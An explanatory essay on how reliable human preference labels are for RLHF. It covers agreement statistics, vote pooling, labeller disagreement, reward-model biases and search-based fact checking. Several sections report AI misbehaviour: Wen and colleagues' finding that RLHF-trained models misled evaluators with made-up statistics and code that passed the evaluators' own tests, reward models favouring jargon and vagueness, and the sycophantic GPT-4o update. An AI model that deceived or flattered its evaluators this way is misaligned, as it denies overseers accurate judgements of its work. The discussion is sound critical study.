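People say that accuracy matters to them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100 before using any of the models. Being factual and informative averaged 88.7, just behind helpfulness at 89.6 and ahead of fluency at 86.8. The participants then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. These ratings were related to length, formatting and the wording of refusals at least as closely as to measures designed to represent the stated qualities.

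Those measures came from the wording of the responses, not from a fact check, so the apparent mismatch between what people said they valued and what they rewarded may not be real. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' opinions of each model, they found that people who gave a quality higher priority did favour models that others perceived as strong on it. People seem to have rewarded the qualities they cared about, as far as they could perceive them.

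An answer that seems accurate to labellers may not be, and people sometimes knowingly choose a false answer, as Bar-Or Nirman's participants often did. But those participants were choosing between a false answer and an admission of ignorance. In the White Mountain pair, labellers who chose B would get the right date and a full account of the war, and would lose only the headings and the assured tone.

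The PRISM participants were better at acting on a preference about length, which is much easier to see than a wrong date. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more.

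## What agreement between labellers does and does not show

Few labelling projects have the resources to check every claim in a long answer, so many instead give the same answers to two or more people and measure how often their verdicts match.

### Raw agreement, kappa and AC1

Suppose two labellers each read 100 answers about the Thirty Years' War and mark the ones that contain a factual error.

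| | Second labeller marks an error | Second labeller marks none |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller marks an error | 2 | 4 |
| First labeller marks none | 4 | 90 |

Raw agreement is the share of matching verdicts, in this case 92 per cent. But each labeller marked only six answers, and two people who each marked six at random would also match most of the time. They would mark the same answer with a probability of 0.06 × 0.06 and both pass it with a probability of 0.94 × 0.94, which makes 88.7 per cent agreement by luck alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

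kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two labellers, and weighted kappa counts close ratings on a scale as partial agreement.

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement differently. It assumes that labellers guess only on answers they find hard, and that a lopsided result means few answers were hard. With two categories, chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of answers marked. Here p is 0.06, so chance agreement is 0.113 and AC1 is 0.91.

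The same 100 answers therefore produce a kappa of 0.29 and an AC1 of 0.91. The two differ so much because the labellers marked so few errors. If the labellers were choosing between two answers and picked each side half the time, expected chance agreement would be 50 per cent under both measures, and 75 per cent agreement would give 0.5 on either. Hosking's agreement figure for factuality is an AC1 and those for Xu's experts are Fleiss' kappas, so ranking them against each other makes little sense.

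Suppose 20 of the 100 answers contain an error, about the rate Hosking's team found in its baseline. The labellers marked only ten different answers between them, so at least ten faulty answers went unmarked by both. All three statistics count those shared mistakes as agreement.

### How labellers can agree and be wrong

Agreement measures how consistent labellers are with each other. If two labellers independently choose the more polished answer 90 per cent of the time, in pairs where the polished answer is always the less accurate one, they match on 82 per cent of pairs. If the polished answer appears equally often on the left and the right, their kappa is 0.64, which researchers often describe as substantial. Yet each picks the more accurate answer only 10 per cent of the time.

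Two careful labellers who each picked the more accurate answer 90 per cent of the time would also agree on 82 per cent of pairs, with the same kappa, so you could not tell from these statistics which two labellers had checked the facts.

Low agreement is more informative than high agreement. When one answer is definitely more accurate, two labellers who choose differently can't both be right. If they agree on 70 per cent of such pairs, their average accuracy is at most 85 per cent and could be as low as 15 per cent.

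### Counting votes and pooling findings

Many projects collect several labels for each pair and keep the majority choice. In the 30-claim model, where the polished answer has three errors and the plain one has a single error, each labeller picks the more accurate answer 46 per cent of the time. A majority of five picks it with a probability of

10 × 0.46³ × 0.54² + 5 × 0.46⁴ × 0.54 + 0.46⁵ = 0.425

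or 42.5 per cent, which is worse than one labeller alone. Condorcet described the principle in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, a larger jury is more reliable, but if each is wrong more often than not, it is less so.

| Labellers voting | Majority correct if each is right 46% of the time | Majority correct if each is right 77% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 77% |
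| 3 | 44% | 87% |
| 5 | 42.5% | 92% |
| 25 | about 34% | over 99% |

Findeis's labellers made the right choice about 77 per cent of the time. Going by the last column, a majority vote of five would be right about 92 per cent of the time, but this assumes that labellers are equally likely to be right on every pair. Suppose instead that they are right 95 per cent of the time on seven pairs in ten, where the error is fairly visible, and 35 per cent of the time on the other three. Their average is still 77 per cent. A majority of five is almost always right on the easy pairs but right only 24 per cent of the time on the hard ones, so its overall accuracy is also 77 per cent. Voting corrects scattered mistakes, but where most labellers make the same mistake, the majority is wrong more often than a single labeller.

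Labellers can do better by pooling what they find. In the model, each labeller checks three claims in the polished answer and has a 28 per cent chance of catching at least one of its errors. The chance that at least one of five labellers does so is

1 − 0.72⁵ = 0.81

If the same five people voted on whether the answer contained an error, and each voted yes only after finding one, a majority would vote yes 14 per cent of the time. When only one or two people found an error, the others would outvote them even though they were right.

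Pooling the errors that labellers find also changes which answer they choose. Suppose the five labellers list all the errors they have found and choose the answer with fewer, tossing a coin if the numbers are equal and going by style only if the list is empty. They would choose the more accurate answer about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 42.5 per cent when they make the same checks but decide by majority vote. The list would be empty for 11 per cent of pairs, whereas a single labeller finds no errors in 65 per cent.

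The 81 per cent figure depends on the labellers choosing independently which claims to check. If all five looked up the same three claims, perhaps those about the three most famous events, the chance would stay at 28 per cent. If they divided the work and checked 15 different claims, it would rise to 89 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that nobody reports an error that isn't there. In Park's experiment, 15.5 per cent of participants reported an error in reasoning that had none. At that rate, at least one of five independent labellers would object to a faultless answer 57 per cent of the time. When labellers' reports are pooled, each reported error therefore needs a source that someone else can check.

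### Agreement on fluency and on facts

In *Read before Generate! Faithful Long Form Question Answering with Machine Reading*, Su, Li and colleagues (2022) measured labellers' agreement on separate qualities of paragraph-length answers. The labellers were fifteen computer science researchers and students. Three of them judged each answer and scored its fluency, relevance and factual correctness from 1 to 3. They judged correctness by checking the factual statements against Wikipedia, other web pages and a reference answer.

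The team compared its question-answering system with a rival, then tested the effect of two of the system's components. The table gives Fleiss' kappa for the labellers' preferences between versions.

| Comparison | Fluency | Relevance | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system and its rival | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| With and without the reading component | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| With and without extra training | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

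In the last two rows, agreement on correctness was barely above chance, even though the labellers had looked things up. The versions in those rows were probably more alike than the two rival systems, which would make it harder to agree on which was more accurate, but the labellers still agreed on which was more fluent. Each comparison used only 50 questions and the systems are long obsolete, so the exact values matter less than the fact that agreement was higher on fluency than on correctness in all three comparisons.

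A check can miss an error, as one of the paper's own scoring examples shows. Hyperthyroidism (an overactive thyroid) usually causes weight loss, but an answer about it received full marks for correctness even though the first symptom it listed was weight gain.

If people agree more readily on fluency than on facts, telling labellers to check facts may improve the labels but lower agreement. This happens in the 30-claim model. Labellers who check nothing and choose the polished answer 70 per cent of the time agree on 58 per cent of pairs and are right on 30 per cent. When each of them checks three claims per answer, they agree on 50 per cent of pairs and are right on 46 per cent. A manager who measured quality by agreement would wrongly conclude that checking had made the labels worse.

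### The same answers in two formats

Labellers may also disagree because of how a project words or structures the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 labellers from a postgraduate computer science course. The study used 720 dialogues, each with two possible replies, from the Anthropic data that Bai and colleagues had collected. In one format, labellers rated each reply from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both replies, chose one or neither, and said how much better it was. Two people labelled each dialogue, and the same people worked in both formats at different times. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

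The experiment did not support the assumption, often made by developers, that comparing answers gives more reliable data than rating them one at a time. Two labellers made the same choice 54 per cent of the time when the researchers converted ratings into preferences, and 59 per cent of the time when the labellers compared the answers directly. The kappas were 0.38 and 0.40 respectively.

Labellers were not much more consistent with themselves than with each other. The preference implied by a person's ratings matched their direct choice for 60 per cent of the dialogues, with a kappa of 0.50. Most of the mismatches involved "no preference" in one format, but in 12 per cent of cases the person's ratings favoured one reply and their direct choice favoured the other.

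Only about a quarter of the dialogues with strong disagreement in one format also had it in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the individual dialogue. Careless clicks could be a simpler explanation. With two labellers per dialogue, one such click can create a strong disagreement, and it is unlikely to recur on the same dialogue. The labellers did not repeat the task in the same format, so the data don't separate the effect of the format from ordinary slips.

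When the researchers removed the strong disagreements, about 13 per cent of the comparisons, weighted kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.72. They take this as a sign that the remaining data are good. But removing disagreements will always raise agreement, whether or not the remaining labels are right. In the 30-claim model, keeping only the pairs on which two labellers agree would produce perfect agreement but reduce the share of correct labels from 46 to 42 per cent. In a pair like the White Mountain one, the filter would discard the label whenever only one labeller had noticed the wrong date.

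The study also derived labels from small language models by measuring how predictable the two replies were to each model. Most pairs of models it compared had a weighted kappa above 0.8, far higher than the human labellers' kappa, yet the models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. The researchers suggest that this agreement may reflect a lack of diversity or a bias the models share.

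### Disagreement as a difference in taste

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that disagreement between labellers is mostly not a fault in the labels. The paper examines two datasets built largely from real users' requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four labellers each, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. NVIDIA's original release left out the samples with high disagreement, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues put them back.

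Labellers disagreed about which answer was better in 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Weighted kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
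|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace made a better gift. One answer listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depended on the person. Neither preference is a mistake. If 60 per cent of people prefer the list, a majority label records it as the better answer and omits the other 40 per cent's preference. Zhang and colleagues therefore object to treating the minority's labels as noise.

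Like Miroyan's defence of public voting, this argument works for length and layout, which were the most common causes of disagreement, but not for dates. The table also can't show how often hidden errors affect the labels. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that errors can be hard to detect during labelling. If one labeller spots a wrong date and the others don't, a researcher who also misses it will attribute the disagreement to length or layout. If every labeller misses it, they may all agree, and the pair won't appear in a sample of disputed pairs.

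### Preferences made up on the spot

The argument from taste relies on the assumption that each labeller has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question months apart. He concluded that they had no settled opinion and had answered anyway.

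The paper applies this idea to labelling and distinguishes four kinds of response. A labeller may have no preference (a non-attitude), construct one on the spot from whatever stands out, misread the task, or have a genuine preference. To tell these apart, the researchers check whether a person gives similar scores to the same item at different times, or to two versions of a request that differ only in wording. They count a gap of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent.

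In PRISM, the dataset of chat ratings, they found 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical exchange twice with a gap of that size. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as misreadings and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache at 89 and then at 15.

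These 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Only eight involved factual questions. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly care about the content. A person who scores a factual answer differently the second time may simply be unsure whether it is true.

Their other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are, not ratings of answers. It includes three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent. Labellers' scores for the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One labeller rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

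The less consistent half of the PluriHarms labellers rated harm about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency does not average out as random noise would. They report that removing inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts, though their appendix gives separate counts of 17 and 11 prompts without explaining how these relate to that percentage.

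In this part of the analysis, inconsistency meant how much a person's ratings varied among requests on the same theme, compared with random selections of their ratings. Someone who rated every request about self-harm at 95 would count as consistent, while someone who distinguished mild requests from severe ones could count as inconsistent. Some of the 13-point gap may therefore reflect how finely people distinguish between requests, rather than whether they have stable views.

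Retesting labellers could help settle the dispute with Zhang and colleagues. If two people disagree about the necklace answers but each makes the same choice a month later, they probably have different tastes. If each often switches, a model trained to represent both preferences would be fitting choices that neither would repeat. Neither paper measured how much disagreement about long factual answers persists on retesting.

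Even a perfectly stable choice may be factually wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues call consistency necessary but not sufficient, because a person can apply the wrong criterion every time. A labeller who misremembers the date of the Battle of White Mountain as 1622 could choose answer A today, next month and with the answers in reverse order. That labeller would pass all of these tests.

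## What models learn from these labels

A labeller who likes headings affects one comparison at a time, but a reward model that learns this preference from thousands of comparisons applies it to every answer a language model writes during training. The language model then learns to use more headings. The harm from labellers' mistakes therefore depends largely on whether the mistakes are random or consistently favour the same features.

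### Random slips and a steady pull

Findeis's labellers picked the more accurate of two answers 77 per cent of the time when they made a choice. If they had clicked at random on a fifth of the pairs, that rate would have fallen to about 72 per cent. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap in score that a reward model learns would shrink from 1.21 to 0.92, but the more accurate answer would still score higher. The gap would be clear with thousands of labels, though chance could hide it with only a few.

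Collecting more labels doesn't correct a consistent bias towards style. In the 30-claim model with the stronger pull towards polish, the polished answer wins 70 per cent of comparisons when both answers are entirely correct, and 63 per cent when the polished answer contains one false claim. A reward model that fitted both figures would give 0.85 points for polish and 0.32 for getting that claim right. Ten times as many labels would make these estimates more precise, but the reward model would still give more than twice as many points for polish as for the correct claim.

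This calculation assumes that the reward model can identify the true claim. It may well have learned the date of the Battle of White Mountain, but on an obscure subject it may have to rely on style alone, as the labeller does.

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) argue in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* that the mistakes hurried people make on complex writing tasks tend to be systematic. Statistical methods designed for randomly flipped labels may therefore not correct them.

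Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. In the example, an answer that is both polished and correct still scores highest, so training doesn't favour errors in themselves. But polish is easier to add than accuracy, because the model can add headings to any answer but can correct a date only if it has learned the right one.

A model can also gain by making its errors less noticeable. A correct claim gains 0.32 points over a false one because labellers notice the false one 10 per cent of the time. If smoother wording cut that to 5 per cent, the difference would be only 0.16 points. A reward model that learned this pattern from the labels would reward the smoother wording even though the claim was still false.

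### Reward models with stronger tastes than people

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's on length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 questions for each. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Both versions had therefore been rewritten and, ideally, differed only in that feature.

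Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged all the pairs except those testing vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because the questions required knowledge of their field. The researchers then scored the same pairs with four open reward models trained on the same preference dataset.

The reward models chose the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time, while people chose it only 33.7 per cent of the time. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20.9 per cent for people. They also chose the vaguer answer about 61 per cent of the time, far more often than people did. They chose the version with a list 89.5 per cent of the time, but this was no more often than people did. They chose the flattering version slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. Three commercial models acting as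 judges chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

In the dispute over Arena's votes, the length result suggests that people dislike extra words as such and may vote for long answers because of the information in them. However, the longer versions also added some content. In the paper's sample answer about exercise, the longer version adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a claim about a stress hormone.

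The labellers also often disagreed with each other. The paper's agreement figure for length implies that all three made the same choice on only about 16 per cent of the pairs it counted. The main result, that the models went against the human majority in 39.4 per cent of evaluations, therefore partly reflects noise in that majority. Noise is less likely to explain the difference in overall taste between the models and the labellers, because random votes would have moved the human figure for length towards 50 per cent, and it was 34.

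Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer had a list, that answer was preferred 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one had jargon, it was preferred 54.4 per cent of the time. People disliked jargon when little else differed, so the jargon-heavy answers in the training data may have been preferred for other reasons, such as greater detail. A reward model trained on answers that combine jargon and detail can learn to reward the jargon itself.

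The scoring can also exaggerate a small preference. A win rate of 54.4 per cent for jargon-heavy answers corresponds to a score gap of 0.18. If two answers differ only in jargon, a reward model with that gap scores the jargon-heavy one higher every time, not 54.4 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning moves the language model towards higher scores, so the model can learn to use jargon regularly even though labellers chose it only slightly more often than not.

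The researchers then created extra training pairs, adding one of the features to each rejected answer, and retrained the reward models on them. The rate at which the models chose the exaggerated version fell by 15 percentage points for length, 26 for jargon and 30 for vagueness, while their average RewardBench scores barely changed. This supports the idea that reward models learn such preferences from their data and can unlearn them. Agreement with the human majority improved clearly for jargon and vagueness, but the improvement for length was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the five features was factual accuracy, so a reward model could stop favouring longer answers and still fail to detect factual errors.

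### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes models' errors harder for people to catch. They had people judge answers from models before and after RLHF, then compared the verdicts with reference labels.

One task used questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words). A model chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. The 35 labellers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. They would have had to read more than 1,200 words a minute to finish the passage in that time. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

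In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests.

The team trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a general reward model trained on Arena votes and once with a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest of the task's official tests. They chose this substitute because labellers in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

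| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Labellers' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Labellers approved more answers after training, although the share of correct answers barely rose. The last column gives the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that labellers accepted as correct. This rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions the model got wrong can't explain why the rate rose.

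After training with the task-specific reward model, the model gave answers that labellers misjudged more than half the time. Labellers must also have rejected more correct answers, because their error rate rose by almost 16 percentage points while their approval rate rose by only 6. In this case, the model's arguments had become harder to judge in general and more persuasive when wrong.

The labellers worked at least as hard after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes for the questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones. The result was also not due to a few gullible people, since at least 71 per cent of labellers in each of the three experiments made more errors after the model was trained.

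Training had changed the models' answers in ways that made the labellers' usual checks ineffective. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one answer but ended up supporting the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the labeller cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

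The trained model's programs were harder to read, and the wrong ones often passed the labellers' own tests. One passed all of the labeller's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests but had an error that was easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a reward given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. The models became more accurate, and the share of wrong answers that labellers accepted rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. But this reward did not encourage the question-answering model to write persuasive arguments, and its answers often left labellers unsure.

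The models had about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and were much smaller and older than current commercial ones. The time limits were short, especially for reading a long passage. Labellers also judged one answer at a time, so they had no second answer that might alert them to a doubtful claim.

### A dispute over the code

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 post for ICLR Blogposts, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the experiment's code and concluded that major bugs may be responsible for much of the result. They report that one reward model was never given the passage the questions were about, and that the code cut most of the examples too short for anyone to answer the question from what remained.

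A reward model that isn't given the passage can't reliably reward correct answers, even if every label it was trained on was right. It can learn only which arguments sound convincing. No company would deliberately build a reward model this way, but a labeller who can't check a date has a milder form of the same problem.

Chandna and colleagues corrected the problems in one of the experiments, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims. But they do not question the general claim that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

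Despite the bugs, the labellers did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. It is unclear whether ordinary RLHF, with a reward model that has access to the relevant text, would have the same effect. A single corrected experiment can't rule out that effect, but the large increases in the table are much weaker evidence about commercial training than they first appear.

### Llama 2 and Command

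Hosking and colleagues looked for signs of the same process in the tone of finished models. In the experiment with assertive and cautious answers, they compared Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with Cohere's 52-billion-parameter Command. Among answers with similar quality ratings, Llama 2's tended to sound more assertive.

Meta trained Llama 2 with RLHF on new answers the model generated during training. Cohere instead fine-tuned Command on existing answers with preference scores. The researchers suggest that RLHF may have improved Llama 2's quality but increased its assertiveness even more.

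They call this evidence preliminary, and it is weak. The models came from different companies and differed in size and training data, any of which could affect tone. Both had learned from human preferences in some form, so the comparison can't show how models sound without such training. A better test would start with two copies of one model and train only one with RLHF. Wen's study compared models before and after RLHF, but it measured how often people caught errors rather than how assertive the answers sounded.

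In the comparison, Command's answers were less assertive but earned similar quality ratings. High quality and an assertive tone can therefore be separated to some extent, so a developer need not accept an overconfident model to get good answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how user feedback contributed to the problem.

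OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also notes that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

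OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before the release. Its automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive user results. It completed the release on 25 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

User approval had therefore helped train the model and then helped justify releasing it. If users enjoyed being agreed with, neither use of their approval would penalise the model for agreeing. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI concedes that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

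Users give a thumbs-up to one answer without seeing another, so it is not a preference label. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had changed several things at once and did not publish measurements of how much each contributed. The account is better evidence that a company can miss this kind of problem than that thumbs-up data alone will cause it.

The episode also seems to conflict with Bharadwaj's results, in which people chose the flattering answer only about half the time. ChatGPT's users may have found praise harder to resist because they were rating replies to their own ideas and worries, whereas Bharadwaj's crowdworkers were reading flattery addressed to an imaginary user.

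### Using comparisons to correct the examples

If people's unreliable comparisons can misdirect training, developers might use them to correct example answers rather than to train the model directly. Developers usually train a model to imitate such answers before RLHF, and the answers may contain errors. Ye and colleagues propose a method for correcting them this way, called iterative label refinement.

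The method divides the examples into two halves and trains a separate model on each. Each model then answers the prompts in the other half, because on its own half it could simply repeat the mistakes it had learned. A labeller compares each new answer with the existing one, and the new answer replaces the existing one if the labeller prefers it. In the main experiments, each round could replace at most 15 per cent of the examples. Finally, the method trains a new model on the whole revised set and repeats the process.

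Ye and colleagues compared label refinement with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. They tested both methods on school mathematics problems, database queries and requests that called for safe, helpful replies. To simulate unreliable people, they used small language models to write the examples and compare answers. DPO brought little or no improvement and sometimes made the model worse, while label refinement did better in all four settings they tested.

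DPO penalises the model for moving away from the starting model. A weak penalty worked best when the comparisons were reliable. When they were unreliable, a weak penalty let the model learn the mistakes in them, but a strong one stopped it from unlearning the errors it had picked up from the examples. Label refinement avoids this problem by training a new model from scratch each time.

The gains in mathematics and database queries are fairly convincing, because a program can check those answers. The test with real people is less convincing. Workers spent one or two minutes writing each of 1,000 example answers, and other workers had 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. One writer explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a forest that does not appear on maps, and a labeller replaced this with a correct definition. Label refinement again beat DPO, but GPT-4o judged the final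 answers. Since the hurried examples were generally shorter than GPT-4's answers, some of the gain could have come from longer, more polished writing rather than fewer errors.

The researchers tested only DPO, and note that RLHF with a separate reward model might behave differently. The time limit was a mild handicap, because the results looked more like those from their simulations with reliable comparisons.

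Refinement still depends on labellers choosing the better answer more often than not. Suppose that only the replacement answer is correct in 100 cases and only the original is correct in another 100. Labellers who are right 70 per cent of the time will correct 70 examples and spoil 30, a net gain of 40, but if they are right 46 per cent of the time, as in the 30-claim model, they will correct 46 and spoil 54, a net loss of 8.

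The method can therefore make good use of labels with many random mistakes, but it does not protect against labellers who strongly favour style. If a plain example dates the Battle of White Mountain to 1620 and the proposed replacement has headings but gives the year as 1622, a labeller who doesn't notice the error may well accept the replacement. The next model would then learn the wrong date from its examples.

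## Ways to make the labels more reliable

Taking more votes, collecting more labels and refining example answers all work only if labellers choose the more accurate answer more often than not. Developers can try to raise that rate by giving labellers better information about the claims. They can also change the question they ask labellers, so that a preference for headings isn't recorded as a judgement of accuracy.

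### Checking each claim with a search engine

A program can do some of the checking that labellers have no time for. One widely used method is SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024. SAFE uses a language model and Google to check a sentence such as "It took place near Prague in 1622 and ended the Bohemian revolt" in five steps:

1. Split it into single claims.
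2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, such as "The Battle of White Mountain took place in 1622."
3. Discard claims that are irrelevant to the question.
4. Write a search query and collect the results, five times by default.
5. Decide whether the results support the claim.

Language models are good at splitting answers into claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misstated the answer it came from, 13 did not make sense on their own, and the model had left out three claims.

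The later steps cause more trouble. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) examined the mistakes of a similar system, which sometimes treated a statement with several parts as one claim and accepted it on evidence for only one part. For example, it could accept the wrong year for the battle because a page places the battle near Prague. The system also relied on ambiguous or outdated pages.

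According to Findeis and colleagues, Wei's team reported that SAFE sometimes did better than non-expert labellers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, independently tested SAFE on 786 claims from biographies. Three people with full internet access judged each claim, and SAFE matched their majority verdict on 84 per cent of the claims. The people may have been wrong in some of the mismatches.

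Zhao and colleagues mainly object that SAFE is slow and expensive. Checking one answer took almost 29 minutes, with the steps running one after another, and cost $0.49. Checking a pair of answers would cost about a dollar, more than the $0.67 that Google's price list implied for a human preference label. They also found that SAFE's repeated searches often return the same pages, and they argue that its relevance filter discards important claims.

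Their own method checks each claim against Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only if Wikipedia doesn't support it. It matched the human majority 89 per cent of the time and cost about 7 cents an answer. The team designed both the method and the test, and biographies suit a method that starts with Wikipedia.

This method counts a claim as false if neither source supports it, so it can mislabel true claims about obscure subjects. FActScore, an older method, was worse in this respect because it used only one Wikipedia page. It rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the page about one of the film's actors didn't mention it.

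### Rare errors and false alarms

A program that classifies single claims accurately can still be poor at choosing between two answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program flags 80 per cent of false claims and 5 per cent of true ones. Answer A has 29 true claims and one false one, and answer B has 30 true claims. The program classifies about 95 per cent of these claims correctly, a higher rate than either method achieved in Zhao's test.

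On average, it will reject 2.25 claims in A and 1.5 in B, and most of those claims will be true. A developer who chooses the answer with fewer rejected claims will pick B 56 per cent of the time and A 22 per cent, and the answers will tie the rest of the time. If the developer tosses a coin to break ties, the choice will be correct 67 per cent of the time.

This calculation treats the false alarms in the two answers as independent. But two accounts of the same war share many claims, and a program that wrongly rejects a shared claim in A will often reject it in B too, in which case the two mistakes cancel out. Comparing the answers' claims with each other before searching would also show that they disagree about the date.

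A person could also review the rejected claims. There would be fewer than four per pair, so at the three minutes per claim that Niwa's labellers needed, the review would take about 11 minutes instead of the three hours needed for all 60 claims. A reviewer who never made a mistake would find the wrong date in 80 per cent of pairs. If a coin toss decided the other pairs, B would win 90 per cent of the time.

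Counting errors also favours short answers. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that the share of supported claims fell from 94.5 per cent at 100 words to 90.5 per cent at about 500. If the biographies made one claim for every ten words, the short one would have about half a false claim on average and the long one almost five. But the long one would also have about 45 true claims, compared with nine. A labeller therefore needs more than a list of errors to judge the whole answer.

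### An AI judge with a search tool

Findeis and colleagues built this kind of checking into an AI judge, a language model that compares answers in place of a person. The model first decides whether the answers contain facts, code or mathematics that a tool could check. It then runs the tool on each answer and uses the results to choose between the answers. The fact-checking tool follows SAFE's steps, except for the relevance filter, and runs up to three searches per claim. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary AI judge instead.

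The team tested the system on LongFact pairwise, the set of paired answers with hand-made errors. Human labellers had been right on this set 77 per cent of the time when they made a choice. The table shows how often GPT-4o agreed with the reference labels.

| Prompt for the ordinary judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: pick the better text | 63% | 81% |
| Detailed: write your own answer first, then compare | 78% | 80% |

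The two results with tools come from practically the same judge, because the system used its tools on about 98 per cent of these pairs and the team reused those runs for both rows. The ordinary judge's prompt mattered only for the remaining pairs. One improvement is 18 points and the other only two because the figures without tools differ.

The detailed prompt therefore produced most of the improvement without any searching. This is probably because writing an answer makes the model recall facts it already has. If it writes that the Battle of White Mountain took place in 1620, it can compare that date with the 1622 in answer A. The study did not test the parts of the prompt separately, so the other instructions may explain the improvement. Still, a developer who compares a search tool only with a simple prompt will overestimate how much searching helps.

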